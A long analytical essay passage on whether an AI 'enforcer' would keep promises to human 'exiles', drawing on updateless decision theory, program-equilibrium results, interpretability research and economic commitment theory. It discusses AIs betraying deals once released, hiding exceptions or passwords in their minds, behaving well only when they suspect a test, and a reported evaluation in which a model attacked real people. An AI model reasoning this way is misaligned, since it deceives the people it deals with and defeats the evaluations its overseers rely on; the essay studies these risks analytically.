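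They study its code without fully understanding it and estimate a 50% chance that it would keep its promise. They let it out because a quarter of the universe in expectation sounds better than what they would get from the next AI somebody builds. Soares thinks that an AI released in this way has no reason to keep its promise. Many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to these people, who would have released them too. Treachery doesn't make the AI's release less likely, and it gets the AI twice as many paperclips.

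Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a laboratory whose rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the laboratory's own AI. The laboratory's AI has a strong reason to make a deal, but even if it could bind itself, the laboratory could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or a mistake.

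The supplement compares the laboratory to someone buying a used car for $8,000. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. If the cars on offer were a random selection, buying one would make sense when more than four in five worked. But salesmen who notice that a buyer can't tell the difference will offer the broken ones. *Can’t we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, a shorter page in the supplement, argues that an AI gains nothing by keeping a deal if people treat "betrayers and dealkeepers alike".

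Soares accepts that people who inspected many AIs would probably approve more of the trustworthy ones. But he thinks a particular AI has a reason to pay only if people can work out whether its code leads to payment or betrayal, and if their decision to release it depends on the answer. An AI that watched its inspectors look in the wrong place can be confident that they didn't understand it, just as an enforcer that finds an expulsion order can be fairly confident that the exiles had no choice.

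Exiles who leave because the odds seem reasonable are in the same position as these inspectors, but their bargain is easier to sustain. Let *a* be the probability that people release the AI if it would give up half the universe in return, and *b* the probability that they release it if it would not. Giving up half the universe is worthwhile for the AI only if *a* is more than twice *b*. In the exile game, the enforcer gives up 20 out of 120, so the corresponding ratio only has to be above 1.2.

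The guarantee's terms are also simpler. Soares points out that people would have to explain what they wanted done with their half of the universe precisely enough that an alien mind could not misread it. Under a guarantee, the enforcer only has to leave existing property alone, although somebody would still have to decide whether a tax or a frozen bank account counts as taking property.

Soares also argues that anybody able to verify such a bargain could probably build an AI that helped people without a bargain. Exiles, however, don't design the enforcer. Even if the ruler knew how to build an enforcer that valued keeping its promises, the exiles would still need to check that the ruler had built one.

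### Three replies to Soares

One commenter on the essay accepted the argument about large shares of the universe but not about small ones, and thought a misaligned AI was fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. The smaller the share an AI would give humans, the less their decision to release it has to depend on whether it would give that share. Suppose people would release an AI with probability 50.5% if it would give them a share and 50% if it would not. Giving them any share up to about 1% is then worthwhile for the AI.

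Soares replies that a superintelligence could become almost certain that its inspectors had not understood it. He thinks that to keep even a single star system, it would need evidence about as strong as 75 coin tosses all landing the same way, and he expects it could get that evidence by studying how humans work. The two sides disagree mostly about how certain an AI could become, and less about what it should do once certain.

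This reply mainly helps poor exiles. If a successful seizure were worth 101 instead of 120, the enforcer should keep the guarantee as long as the prior probability that an accurate forecast had affected the exiles' departure was above about 1%. For richer exiles, that probability would have to be more than slight.

Other agents might also judge the enforcer. Suppose the exiles would have left regardless, but a foreign power will offer the enforcer trade worth 30 only if its policy is to spare such people. Keeping the guarantee is then worth 130. If the foreign power waits to see what happens, this is an ordinary reputation effect, and an enforcer that follows CDT would also respond to it. Under UDT and FDT, the enforcer also has a reason to keep its word if the foreign power has already examined its program and decided.

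Soares doubts that many traders would refuse to deal with an AI because it had cheated people who could not read its mind. He also describes how the AI could cheat selectively, by hiding a password in an obscure part of its mind and dealing honestly only with those able to find it. A superintelligent trader would find the password, while humans would see only a complicated system that looks mostly trustworthy. This could put off traders who can almost follow the AI's reasoning but get lost in the hidden part, and Soares is unsure how much concealment would be worthwhile.

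An honest enforcer might instead help the exiles verify its intentions. Soares agrees that an AI that would keep its word has a strong incentive to make itself easy to read. But an AI that would break its word has an even stronger incentive to seem easy to read. In the exile game, being believed is worth 100 to an honest enforcer and 120 to a dishonest one. The book's supplement adds that people would not know whether the inspection tools an AI gave them worked, and that an AI able to design robust safeguards could also design ones it could later get around.

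Help from the enforcer is therefore useful only if a dishonest enforcer could not provide the same help. For example, exiles could bring their own inspectors and tools and ask the enforcer only for access. Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, suggests that a reliable method of getting an AI to reveal what it knows could make the exiles' choice depend on what the enforcer would do. The exiles would then not need to understand the enforcer's whole mind, but somebody would have to find such a method first. Another commenter on Soares's essay worked through his list of obstacles and concluded that small bargains should be possible between people who could not be manipulated and an AI that had made itself completely readable to them.

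### Agents that read each other's programs

A third commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had once seemed to suggest that a human could expect an agent of this kind to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky answered that he had been thinking of players who could simulate each other accurately, and hadn't realised the discussion was about humans. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied players with this ability in detail.

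*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's source code as input and then chooses an action. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of it. If both players submit this program, the programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting something else. But a trivial difference between the programs, such as an extra space, makes them defect.

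FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, is less fragile. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if and only if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make C true. The logical system in which they search can reproduce this reasoning, so it can prove "if C is provable, then C is true". According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove C. Each FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that this works even if the two programs are in different programming languages.

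The exile game is easier in one respect, because only the exiles need to read the other player's program. They could easily verify a program whose only instruction was to keep the guarantee once they had left. An enforcer that chooses by policy is harder to read, because it has to work out whether the exiles' departure depended on its answer while the exiles are trying to predict that answer. Löb's theorem shows that this kind of circular reasoning can end in cooperation, at least for programs built like FairBot.

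The same research produced PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it but defects against some programs that would cooperate with anyone. An enforcer modelled on PrudentBot would keep its word to exiles who had read its program and rob those who would have left whatever it did.

Lin and colleagues explain that programs that read each other can sustain, in a game played only once, every feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as that player could secure alone. The enforcer might keep its guarantee, or it might use a program that openly takes most of the exiles' property and leaves them just enough to make leaving better than fighting. The exiles could learn what they were being offered by reading the program, but that would not ensure that the offer was fair.

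These results assume that each player sees the complete program the other will run, and that nobody can change it afterwards. FairBot also needs enough time to search for proofs. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can determine how every possible program will behave, so a player may be trustworthy even if nobody can prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares use proof as a simplified substitute for other kinds of reasoning, and don't expect real AI systems to rely on it.

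The most capable AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on enormous lists of numbers, so another player can't easily read their strategy. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by having language models write strategies as ordinary source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a response, and improves it using game scores and tests of whether the code runs. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a simulated world where agents gather food together. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with first showing that language models can interpret each other's strategies in this way.

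An enforcer could publish a short program setting out how it will treat exiles' property. The exiles could read the program but not the neural network that had agreed to run it, so they would have to judge whether the network would still run it after they left.

### Reading an AI's intentions

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks. Their tools are improving but can't yet provide the information exiles need. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used to focus on fully explaining how neural networks work. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it now gives priority to research likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate why Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved, for example by launching cyberattacks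 on real people. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which Smith and colleagues describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. The tool uses two language models trained together. The first turns a snapshot of the activity into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the snapshot from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have preserved much of the information. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even understandable, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. The tool also helped automated investigators examine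 a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims.

A model's intentions are becoming harder to learn from what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people can monitor that text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

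Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that networks mix unrelated concepts together less than many researchers believed, and that much of the apparent mixing came from design flaws in early networks and from weak tools. This matters because such mixing would make individual neurons hard to interpret. In an improved version of one well-known image model, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is correct, we would need to know more than what each neuron responds to before we could predict how the whole system will treat people it no longer needs.

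While the exiles are still at home, an enforcer may have no plan to rob them, simply because it hasn't yet considered the question. A perfect record of its thoughts at that point would reveal no bad intentions. To find out what it would decide later, inspectors would have to reconstruct its reasoning or put a copy of it in the situation and see what it did.

### Tests that the enforcer might recognise

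If the exiles tell a copy of the enforcer that they have left, the copy might spare them only because it suspects a test. The audit that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe found cases in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

An enforcer's suspicion that it is being tested can protect the exiles if the suspicion is just as strong when they have really left. Let *t* be the enforcer's probability that it is in a test whose result will decide whether the exiles leave. Passing the test would bring about a departure worth 100, whereas sparing exiles who have really left would lose 20. Even under CDT, an enforcer that cares how much the real enforcer gains should keep the guarantee if 100*t* > 20(1 − *t*), or *t* > 1/6. But if the enforcer suspects a test only when there is one, it will pass the test and then rob the exiles after they really leave.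 Soares expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, partly because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation that people could build for it.

Today's models also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker behaviour in models from other companies.

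An enforcer that made this mistake could seize real property, believing that nobody owned it. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation was simulated. By that advice, the exiles should refuse to leave after a failed test, whatever excuse the enforcer gave. The experiments also suggest that the enforcer's answers to direct questions would be a poor guide to its conduct.

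A passed test is weaker evidence, but it doesn't have to be conclusive. Suppose the exiles leave if and only if the enforcer passes, and an enforcer that would keep the guarantee always passes. If an enforcer that would rob them passes 80% of the time, seizing is worth 0.8 × 120 = 96, less than the 100 for keeping the guarantee. If it passes 90% of the time, seizing is worth 108. An enforcer that follows UDT or FDT therefore has enough reason to keep its word if the test would have more than a one-in-six chance of exposing it as a robber. It would not be enough for the test to expose one in six untrustworthy enforcers on average, because an enforcer that knew it was good at recognising tests could still expect to get away with seizing.

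### The enforcer's successor

The system that the exiles examine may not be the one that later decides what to do with their property, because a guarantee has no end date and the ruler can replace the enforcer or let it improve itself. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep deals, especially if their training has taught them to talk like honourable people. But they think we should regard a much smarter version as a different person. They compare it, while warning against taking the comparison too far, to an adult who doesn't feel bound by promises made at age four. The weaker system might be sincere but wrong about what it will later think.

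A successor that follows UDT or FDT would ask whether the exiles' departure depended on its own policy. Suppose they examined only its predecessor, and would have left because the predecessor seemed trustworthy, whatever the successor's policy. Then the successor has the same reason to seize as if soldiers had driven them out, even if they judged the predecessor well.

The answer changes if the exiles could foresee how the enforcer would develop. They might have studied the process that produces each new version, or found that each version checks that the next will keep the guarantee. If the successor thinks the exiles' forecast may have depended on its own policy, the earlier calculation applies. If such forecasts are right nine times in ten, the successor should keep the guarantee when the prior probability of that dependence is above about 20%.

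A predecessor that wants the exiles to leave therefore has a reason to build a successor that will keep the guarantee, if the exiles can verify what it is building. Verifying this is much harder than checking the present system, which inspectors can test. The successor does not exist yet, and because it will be stronger, it may reason in ways that neither the inspectors nor the present enforcer can follow.

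The exiles might do better to ask that the system they examined remain in charge of their property, unchanged, while the ruler uses newer systems for everything else. A small, fixed system would be easier to test repeatedly, and the exiles would be predicting the behavior of the same system that later made the decision. They would still have to consider whether one of the newer systems could bypass it.

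## The standpoint from which the policy is chosen

Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that is best by its prior. That leaves open whose prior it should use and from what date. When a new enforcer replaces the one the exiles examined, the choice of prior can determine whether the exiles keep their property.

Suppose one group of exiles has already left and a second will leave next year. Both judge enforcers correctly nine times in ten. The ruler now switches on a new enforcer, which knows from its training data that the first group has gone. What it does depends on where it stands when it compares policies:

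| Standpoint | First group, already gone | Second group, once it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Before either group made its bargain | Keep (90 against 12) | Keep (90 against 12) |
| The enforcer's own construction | Seize (120 against 100) | Keep (90 against 12) |
| The ruler's present position, whatever the date | Seize (120 against 100) | Seize (120 against 100) |

The enforcer in the middle row follows UDT faithfully. It gives no weight to what it has learned since its construction, but its prior already included the first group's departure. A UDT enforcer that first runs after some exiles have left will therefore spare them only if its prior omits their departure. Engineers who train systems on recent history would have to exclude it deliberately. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that what updatelessness requires depends on which earlier point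 of view one has in mind.

People can also disagree about the prior. The ruler may think the exiles judge correctly nine times in ten, while the exiles think they do no better than a coin toss. An enforcer that adopted the ruler's prior would keep the guarantee, but one that adopted the exiles' prior would seize, because 1/2 is below the 6/11 threshold.

Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a hypothetical case in which designers want an AI to use their prior. They have narrowed it down to two candidates but can't tell which is theirs, and an AI that gave both equal weight would cause what they regard as a catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which prior is theirs and then use it. So even designers who favour UDT may need a system that updates on this one question.

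### Taxing what people have already built

Economists encountered the problem of dates when they studied taxes on capital. In the standard exercise, a government chooses all present and future taxes at once and can bind itself to them permanently. It tries to make a typical household as well off as possible while paying for its own spending. Barro and Chari (2024) explain in *Taxation of Capital* that even with this power to bind itself, the government begins by taking capital that already exists.

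A tax on future investment discourages people from investing, but a surprise tax on existing factories comes too late to discourage anyone from building them. The planner therefore takes enough of the existing assets to pay for all its future spending, or all of them if they are worth less than that. It then promises never to impose such a levy again, and keeps the promise. Barro and Chari call this the "period-zero problem". An enforcer that chooses its policy from the standpoint of its own construction has the same problem, because it robs exiles who left before its first day and deals honestly with everyone after that.

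Banning a direct levy doesn't solve the problem, because the planner then sets the initial tax rate on asset income above 100%. If the rules cap that rate at 100%, the planner charges the maximum and keeps later rates high to recover part of the forbidden levy. Barro and Chari cite Straub and Werning's finding that these high rates can last a long time, and sometimes for ever. A guarantee that forbade only "seizure" would leave the enforcer similar substitutes, such as transfer fees or a tax on the exiles' income from the old country.

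Chari and two colleagues found a restriction that works better. The planner may use any tax it likes, but it must leave households with at least a fixed value of wealth, measured by what that wealth is worth to them:

*W*₀ = (1 − *l*₀) / (1 + *τ*₀) × (*k*₀ + *b*₀) × *u*′(*c*₀) ≥ the promised floor

Here *l*₀ is the levy, *τ*₀ is the tax on consumption, *k*₀ and *b*₀ are the household's capital and government bonds, and *u*′(*c*₀) is the value to the household of a little more consumption. If the floor is high enough, the planner chooses no levy and has no reason to use the indirect substitutes. For the exiles, this suggests a guarantee that protects the value of their property to them, whatever instrument the enforcer uses.

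The next planner could still declare a new period zero and start with a levy of its own. Barro and Chari consider it odd to treat the first period as special, because there is usually no reason for the ability to make binding promises to appear on the day the economist's model begins. They prefer an arrangement in which each policymaker honours the floor it inherited and in return sets the floor for its successor. If the floors are high enough, no policymaker wants a levy.

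The bottom row of the table has a counterpart in economics. In *Nonlinear Capital Taxation Without Commitment*, governments set taxes one period at a time. They care about everyone's welfare and dislike inequality, yet at every date the most tempting departure from the plan is a tax that takes all capital.

### Choosing as if long ago

A central bank can avoid having a period zero by choosing its conduct from an imaginary date in the distant past. Woodford (1999) proposed this in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted in an Era of Price Stability?* and called it the "timeless perspective". In his example, a bank that picks its best plan at date *t*₀ will aim, at each later date *t*, for an output gap of

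*x*ₜ = *Xμ*^(*t* − *t*₀ + 1) − *θ* Σ *μ*^*j* *u*ₜ₋ⱼ

The output gap *x* is the difference between actual and potential output, and *X* is the bank's ideal gap. The *u* terms are shocks to prices, with *j* running from 0 back to the starting date, *θ* is a positive number, and *μ* lies between 0 and 1.

The first term corresponds to the capital levy. It is a temporary boom that the bank creates because people formed their earlier expectations before *t*₀ and can't revise them. The boom fades as *t* moves away from *t*₀, but a bank that starts afresh gets a new one. If *t*₀ is moved infinitely far into the past, the first term disappears and only the response to shocks remains. The bank can then recalculate its plan every month and get the same result, as long as its aims and its model of the economy stay the same.

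An enforcer that took this view would ask which policy it would have wanted before any exiles had formed expectations about it. It would keep the guarantee to both groups. Woodford compares the reasoning to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which fair principles are those that people would choose before knowing their own place in society.

The timeless perspective differs from UDT in what it does with new knowledge. In *Principled Policymaking in an Uncertain World*, Woodford (2011) has the bank imagine choosing long ago but with its present understanding of how the economy works. It need not follow a path calculated from a model it has since discarded. It may reconsider its targets when its model changes, but not because a promise has become inconvenient. Woodford warns that an authority without this discipline would always be tempted to use "any pretext, however minor" to reopen its commitments.

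He therefore recommends committing to general principles and leaving the details open. A central bank can describe its policy as a list of daily trades, a formula for the interest rate, a target for inflation, or a set of principles for choosing targets. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, the rates that many borrowers paid stopped moving with the rate the Federal Reserve controls. A fixed formula for that rate would have made policy too tight, but a bank committed to a target could have adjusted. Similarly, a guarantee that protects the value of the exiles' property would still hold after a change of currency made a list of protected accounts obsolete.

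An enforcer has to decide which new facts count as understanding and which are news about its own position. It must set aside the fact that the exiles have gone. But if historians discover a century later that exiles of that period were no better than chance at judging enforcers, that is knowledge of how the world worked. An enforcer that takes the timeless perspective should use it, and will then seize. A UDT enforcer would do the same if its prior had allowed for the discovery, because "keep the promise unless the exiles turn out to have been poor judges" was one of its available policies. Only an enforcer whose prior treated the exiles' skill as certain would still keep the promise.

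Woodford's standpoint also doesn't single out one policy. *Optimal Monetary Policy Rules from a Timeless Perspective* shows that other policies which are timeless in the same sense may do better than his. Woodford points out that central banks brought inflation down in the 1980s without any outside device forcing them to, which suggests that institutions can discipline themselves. But central banks have not taken up his full proposal. According to Clerc and Boianovsky (2026), in *Michael Woodford’s Interest & Prices after 20 years*, neither they nor prominent economists have so far endorsed an explicit commitment to the kind of history-dependent rule he favours. Exiles therefore could not point to a central bank that has publicly bound itself in this way for decades.

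### What an enforcer loses by refusing to update

An agent that refuses to update is harder to coerce. For example, the gang that vowed to burn granaries unless it received silver would have had nothing to gain by making this threat if the enforcer ignored such threats.

This strength depends on the prior being right. Suppose the enforcer starts out confident that gangs leave such enforcers alone, but in fact most gangs burn granaries out of spite. After ten fires, an ordinary learner would conclude that refusing doesn't deter anyone. But a gang that expected the enforcer to reason this way would light ten fires to make it draw that conclusion. The enforcer has to decide in advance, using only its prior, how many fires should change its mind. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use doesn't solve the problem, because others can try to influence that decision too. Refusing to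 act on more kinds of evidence makes the enforcer harder to manipulate but slower to correct its mistakes.

An updateless agent can still learn and respond as its earlier self would have wanted, but this helps only if the earlier self weighed the possibilities sensibly.

Demski's essay shows how a bad prior can control an agent's choices. In its example, your prior gave you a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to update like an ordinary agent. You were born on Earth instead, and Omega asks you for $100 in a counterfactual mugging. If the lizards' reward is large enough, under UDT you refuse because the lizards would reward that policy, even though you know you will never meet them. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, but a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds.

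The exiles could lose their property in the same way. Suppose the enforcer's prior puts a one-in-a-million chance on a world whose rulers reward enforcers that would rob exiles in this one. If the reward is above about 78 million, its expected value outweighs the difference between 90 and 12, and the enforcer robs the exiles. Evidence that this other world doesn't exist makes no difference, because the enforcer still gives that world its prior weight.

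Demski considers requiring an agent to update on each fact eventually, even if it ignores the fact for a long time. He doesn't firmly endorse this as a rule of rationality. It would deal with the lizards, and it would end the payments to an Omega that returned every week about the same coin. For exiles, however, the guarantee would expire, because the enforcer would eventually update on their departure and seize what the guarantee had protected.

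In the essay, Demski also suggests treating the agent's hypotheses as parties that bargain with one another, so that a "greedy" hypothesis like Lizard World can't demand too much of the others. He calls his account hand-wavy and leaves the details as an open problem.

### Ignoring a digit of pi

Omega can also replace the coin with a remote binary digit of pi that you can't calculate. It asks for your $100 if the digit is 0, and if the digit is 1 it rewards you provided you would have paid had it been 0. Before anyone calculates the digit, you consider 0 and 1 equally likely, so paying is as good a policy as it is with a coin.

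Then someone works out that the digit is 0. Unlike a coin toss, which could have gone the other way, the digit could never have been 1. An agent that still pays is "logically updateless", meaning that it disregards the results of calculations as well as observations. Demski expects readers who are happy to keep paying on a coin toss to feel less comfortable here, especially if Omega returns every week about the same digit.

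*Disentangling four motivations* finds only limited grounds for logical updatelessness. An agent that rewrites its own program could choose to keep using the mathematical beliefs it held at that moment. But according to the essay, an agent has no compelling reason to ignore mathematical facts it already knew when it started.

This matters to exiles because a capable enforcer learns a lot by thinking. Suppose the exiles used a published computer program to inspect the enforcer, and left when the program approved it. At the time, the enforcer couldn't work out whether the program could tell honest enforcers from dishonest ones, so it gave even odds that the program never made mistakes or would have approved anyone. Keeping the promise was then worth 100 and seizing was worth ½ × 120 = 60. A century later, the enforcer works out that the program would have approved anyone. If it uses that result,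 keeping the promise is still worth 100 but seizing is worth 120.

The exiles would be safe only if the enforcer disregarded a proof it had completed itself. It would have to disregard the proof selectively, because the same mathematics might be useful for building bridges or designing its successor.

### Revising the prior when something new comes up

An agent can also come across possibilities it had never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its plan even then. An open-minded agent revises its prior to what it should have been at the outset, had the agent been aware of the new possibility. It then switches to the best policy by the revised prior among those that fit what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating, which shifts probability between hypotheses already on the agent's list.

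The game of Chicken illustrates the idea. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If Alice would drive on no matter what, the opponent swerves and she loses nothing. If she would swerve when the opponent drives on, the opponent drives on and she loses 1. She would lose 10 in a crash. Alice should therefore choose the policy of never swerving.

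Some opponents might be crazy and drive on whatever Alice does. If the chance of a crazy opponent is *c*, Alice loses 10*c* on average by never swerving and 1 by swerving, so she should swerve if *c* is above one in ten. Suppose Alice has never considered crazy opponents until she sees one drive on. A closed-minded Alice keeps going and may be killed, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy opponents in the first place and swerves if it is above one in ten.

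A sane opponent can exploit this by driving on just to make her consider that he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent doesn't revise its plan whenever revision would let an opponent exploit it, but that agent crashes into opponents who really are crazy. They prefer the first version, even though others can sometimes exploit it. They leave open how an agent should set its priors and how it should treat mathematical discoveries.

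Open-mindedness would let an enforcer correct its mistakes, but it may be bad for exiles. Suppose their land turns out, long after they leave, to contain a mineral that nobody had thought valuable, so that a seizure would be worth 900 instead of 120. The enforcer decides it should originally have given such a discovery a 10% probability. A policy of always keeping the guarantee is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, while keeping it unless the land proves this valuable is worth 0.9 × (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 900) = 162, as long as the exiles leave just as readily.

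The exiles would have left just as readily, because they hadn't thought of the mineral either. Exiles will often miss the same possibilities as the enforcer, and when they do, their departure can't have depended on how the enforcer would respond to those possibilities. If the exiles had foreseen the danger and treated the exception as a plan to rob them, the policy with the exception would have been worth only 0.1 × 180 = 18.

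### A promise meant to last for centuries

Over a long period, small risks to the guarantee add up. Suppose the ruler replaces the enforcer every ten years, and each replacement has a 2% chance of starting with a prior in which the exiles have already gone. Over 300 years there are 30 replacements, and the chance that none of them makes this mistake is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

Barro and Chari allow for a small chance in each period that a new regime will repudiate old promises, perhaps after a war or a change of constitution. If the chance is very small, they expect the best tax policy to stay much the same. The Soviet government defaulted on all the Tsars' bonds, while French governments after the Second World War did not fully repudiate their predecessors' bonds. Barro and Chari consider it less clear how far new regimes respect private property, which is what worries the exiles.

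If each enforcer built its successor to reason from the same standpoint, the chain of enforcers would correspond to policymakers who set floors for one another. Researchers say that an agent's properties "tile" if they persist as the agent changes itself or builds successors. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles, and suspected that an agent with a broad prior would change itself out of ignorance. The first tiling results for UDT, by Demski and colleagues, came in March 2025. Earlier research had focused on agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Löb's theorem, which is also used to show that two FairBots cooperate, was an obstacle for such agents, but agents that reason with probabilities avoid it. The new results are basic, though, and a ruler can still break the chain by replacing the enforcer with a different kind of system.

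The exiles could ask the ruler to write the standpoint into the guarantee, so that every later enforcer must judge their case as of the day before the offer. The enforcer would still have to work out what it would have thought on that day. If it keeps too much of its present knowledge, it will know that the exiles left and what their forecasts missed, and will seize, but if it sets too much aside, it will repeat the errors of a cruder machine. The guarantee would need to list the kinds of later knowledge that count, but its drafters can't foresee what people will discover in 300 years.

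### What the enforcer would offer

So far the enforcer has promised to let the exiles keep everything, and has then either kept or broken that promise. If the exiles can predict the enforcer well, it could promise them less. Suppose their property is worth 20 to either side, and fighting would leave them with 5. They will go into exile if they can keep more than 5, so the enforcer can announce that it will take 14 and let them keep 6, and then do exactly that.

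The enforcer ends up with 114, of which 100 is the value of a peaceful departure and 14 is what it takes from the exiles. It would get 100 if it let them keep everything, and nothing if they foresaw a total seizure and stayed. Policy selection therefore makes the enforcer's promise believable, but does not lead it to promise that the exiles can keep everything.

The exiles' doubts force the enforcer to offer them more. If they think there is a 20% chance that the enforcer will break its word and take everything, a promise of 6 is worth only 4.8 to them and they will stay. The enforcer has to promise more than 6.25. If they think the chance is 50%, it has to promise more than 10. In this respect, an enforcer that becomes easier to trust can take most of what the exiles own while promising them less.

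The exiles can bargain too, because their departure is worth 100 to the enforcer. It would rather let them leave with all 20 than fight, and would even pay them to go if it had to. An equal division of the gains from peace would leave the exiles with 62.5, which is all their property plus 42.5 from the treasury. Neither UDT nor FDT favours that division over the one that leaves them 6. Which one the two sides reach depends on what each expects the other to accept.

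### Exceptions and threats

An enforcer can also get better terms for itself by adding exceptions. Exiles take into account any exception they notice. If they are offered 6 but a clause lets the enforcer take everything in one case out of ten, they expect to keep 5.4, so they still leave. If the clause covers one case in five, they expect to keep 4.8, so they stay. But an exception they overlook doesn't make them less likely to leave, however wide it is. An enforcer that chooses by policy therefore has a reason to put its exceptions where exiles are least likely to look, such as in the definition of "property" or in rules for emergencies nobody has yet imagined.

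Economists have studied when an exception does no harm to trust. Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) examines governments' proposals for one-time wealth taxes to pay off public debt. In theory, such a levy need not discourage later saving or make it harder for the government to raise money if people fully anticipated the circumstances that trigger it, outsiders can verify them and the government doesn't control them. In practice, property owners resist, and in a democracy the resulting delay lets them move their capital abroad. Levies succeeded in cases like Japan after the Second World War, where an outside power imposed the tax.

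Exiles could insist on the same conditions. A clause allowing a levy after an earthquake of a stated size, confirmed by foreign observatories, would meet them, but one allowing a levy whenever the enforcer found the exiles "hostile" would not, because the enforcer would be judging its own case.

Threats can lower the offer further. Suppose the enforcer adopts a policy of destroying everything that resisters own, at a loss to itself of 30. Fighting would now leave the exiles with nothing instead of 5, so an offer of 1 is enough, and the enforcer gets 119. If there is a chance *f* that the exiles will fight anyway, the threat is worth making when 119(1 − *f*) − 30*f* is more than 114(1 − *f*), or when *f* is below 1/7. Exiles who predict the enforcer well and give way to what they foresee are therefore the safest people to threaten. Their best protection is to be known to fight any enforcer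 that makes such a threat, because the enforcer would then get −30 by threatening and 114 by not threatening.

### Racing to commit first

Each side would therefore like to settle its own policy first and have the other adapt to it. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the danger in this, using agents that care only about the consequences of their acts and not about how they came to face their options. Such agents are "bullies", because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats. In a game of Chicken between two of them, the first to throw away its steering wheel wins, but if both do so before either notices, they crash.

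An agent loses the race to commit first if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. It can learn of the other's commitment just by thinking carefully about what the other will do. This gives each agent a reason to commit early, while it still knows little, although both would do better if they thought for longer. Kokotajlo points out that adopting an updateless policy is like making many commitments at once. He also thinks the problem could be worse for AI systems than for people, because a machine can make a drastic commitment just by changing its code.

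In the exile game, the enforcer might commit to leaving the exiles 6 without finding out whether they have sworn to refuse anything less than 20. If it thinks there is a probability *h* that they have, an offer of 6 is worth 114(1 − *h*) to it and an offer of 20 is worth 100. It should make the low offer if *h* is below about 12%.

The exiles have much less to lose. If they hold out for 20 and the enforcer has already committed itself to 6, they fight and end up with 5 instead of 6. Holding out is the better gamble for them unless they are more than about 93% sure that the enforcer won't move. An enforcer that understood this might hesitate to make an offer so low that the exiles would lose almost nothing by refusing it.

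The danger remains even when both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but end up at war because they have slightly different ideas of a fair demand. He mentions two standard definitions of a fair bargain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If the ruler can't pay the exiles anything beyond their own property, the Nash solution lets them keep all 20 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lets them keep about 18.3. Exiles bound to the Nash solution and an enforcer bound to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would fight over less than 2, and the enforcer would lose more than 100 in the fight.

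A later essay, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work for the narrower purpose of stopping a small conflict between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

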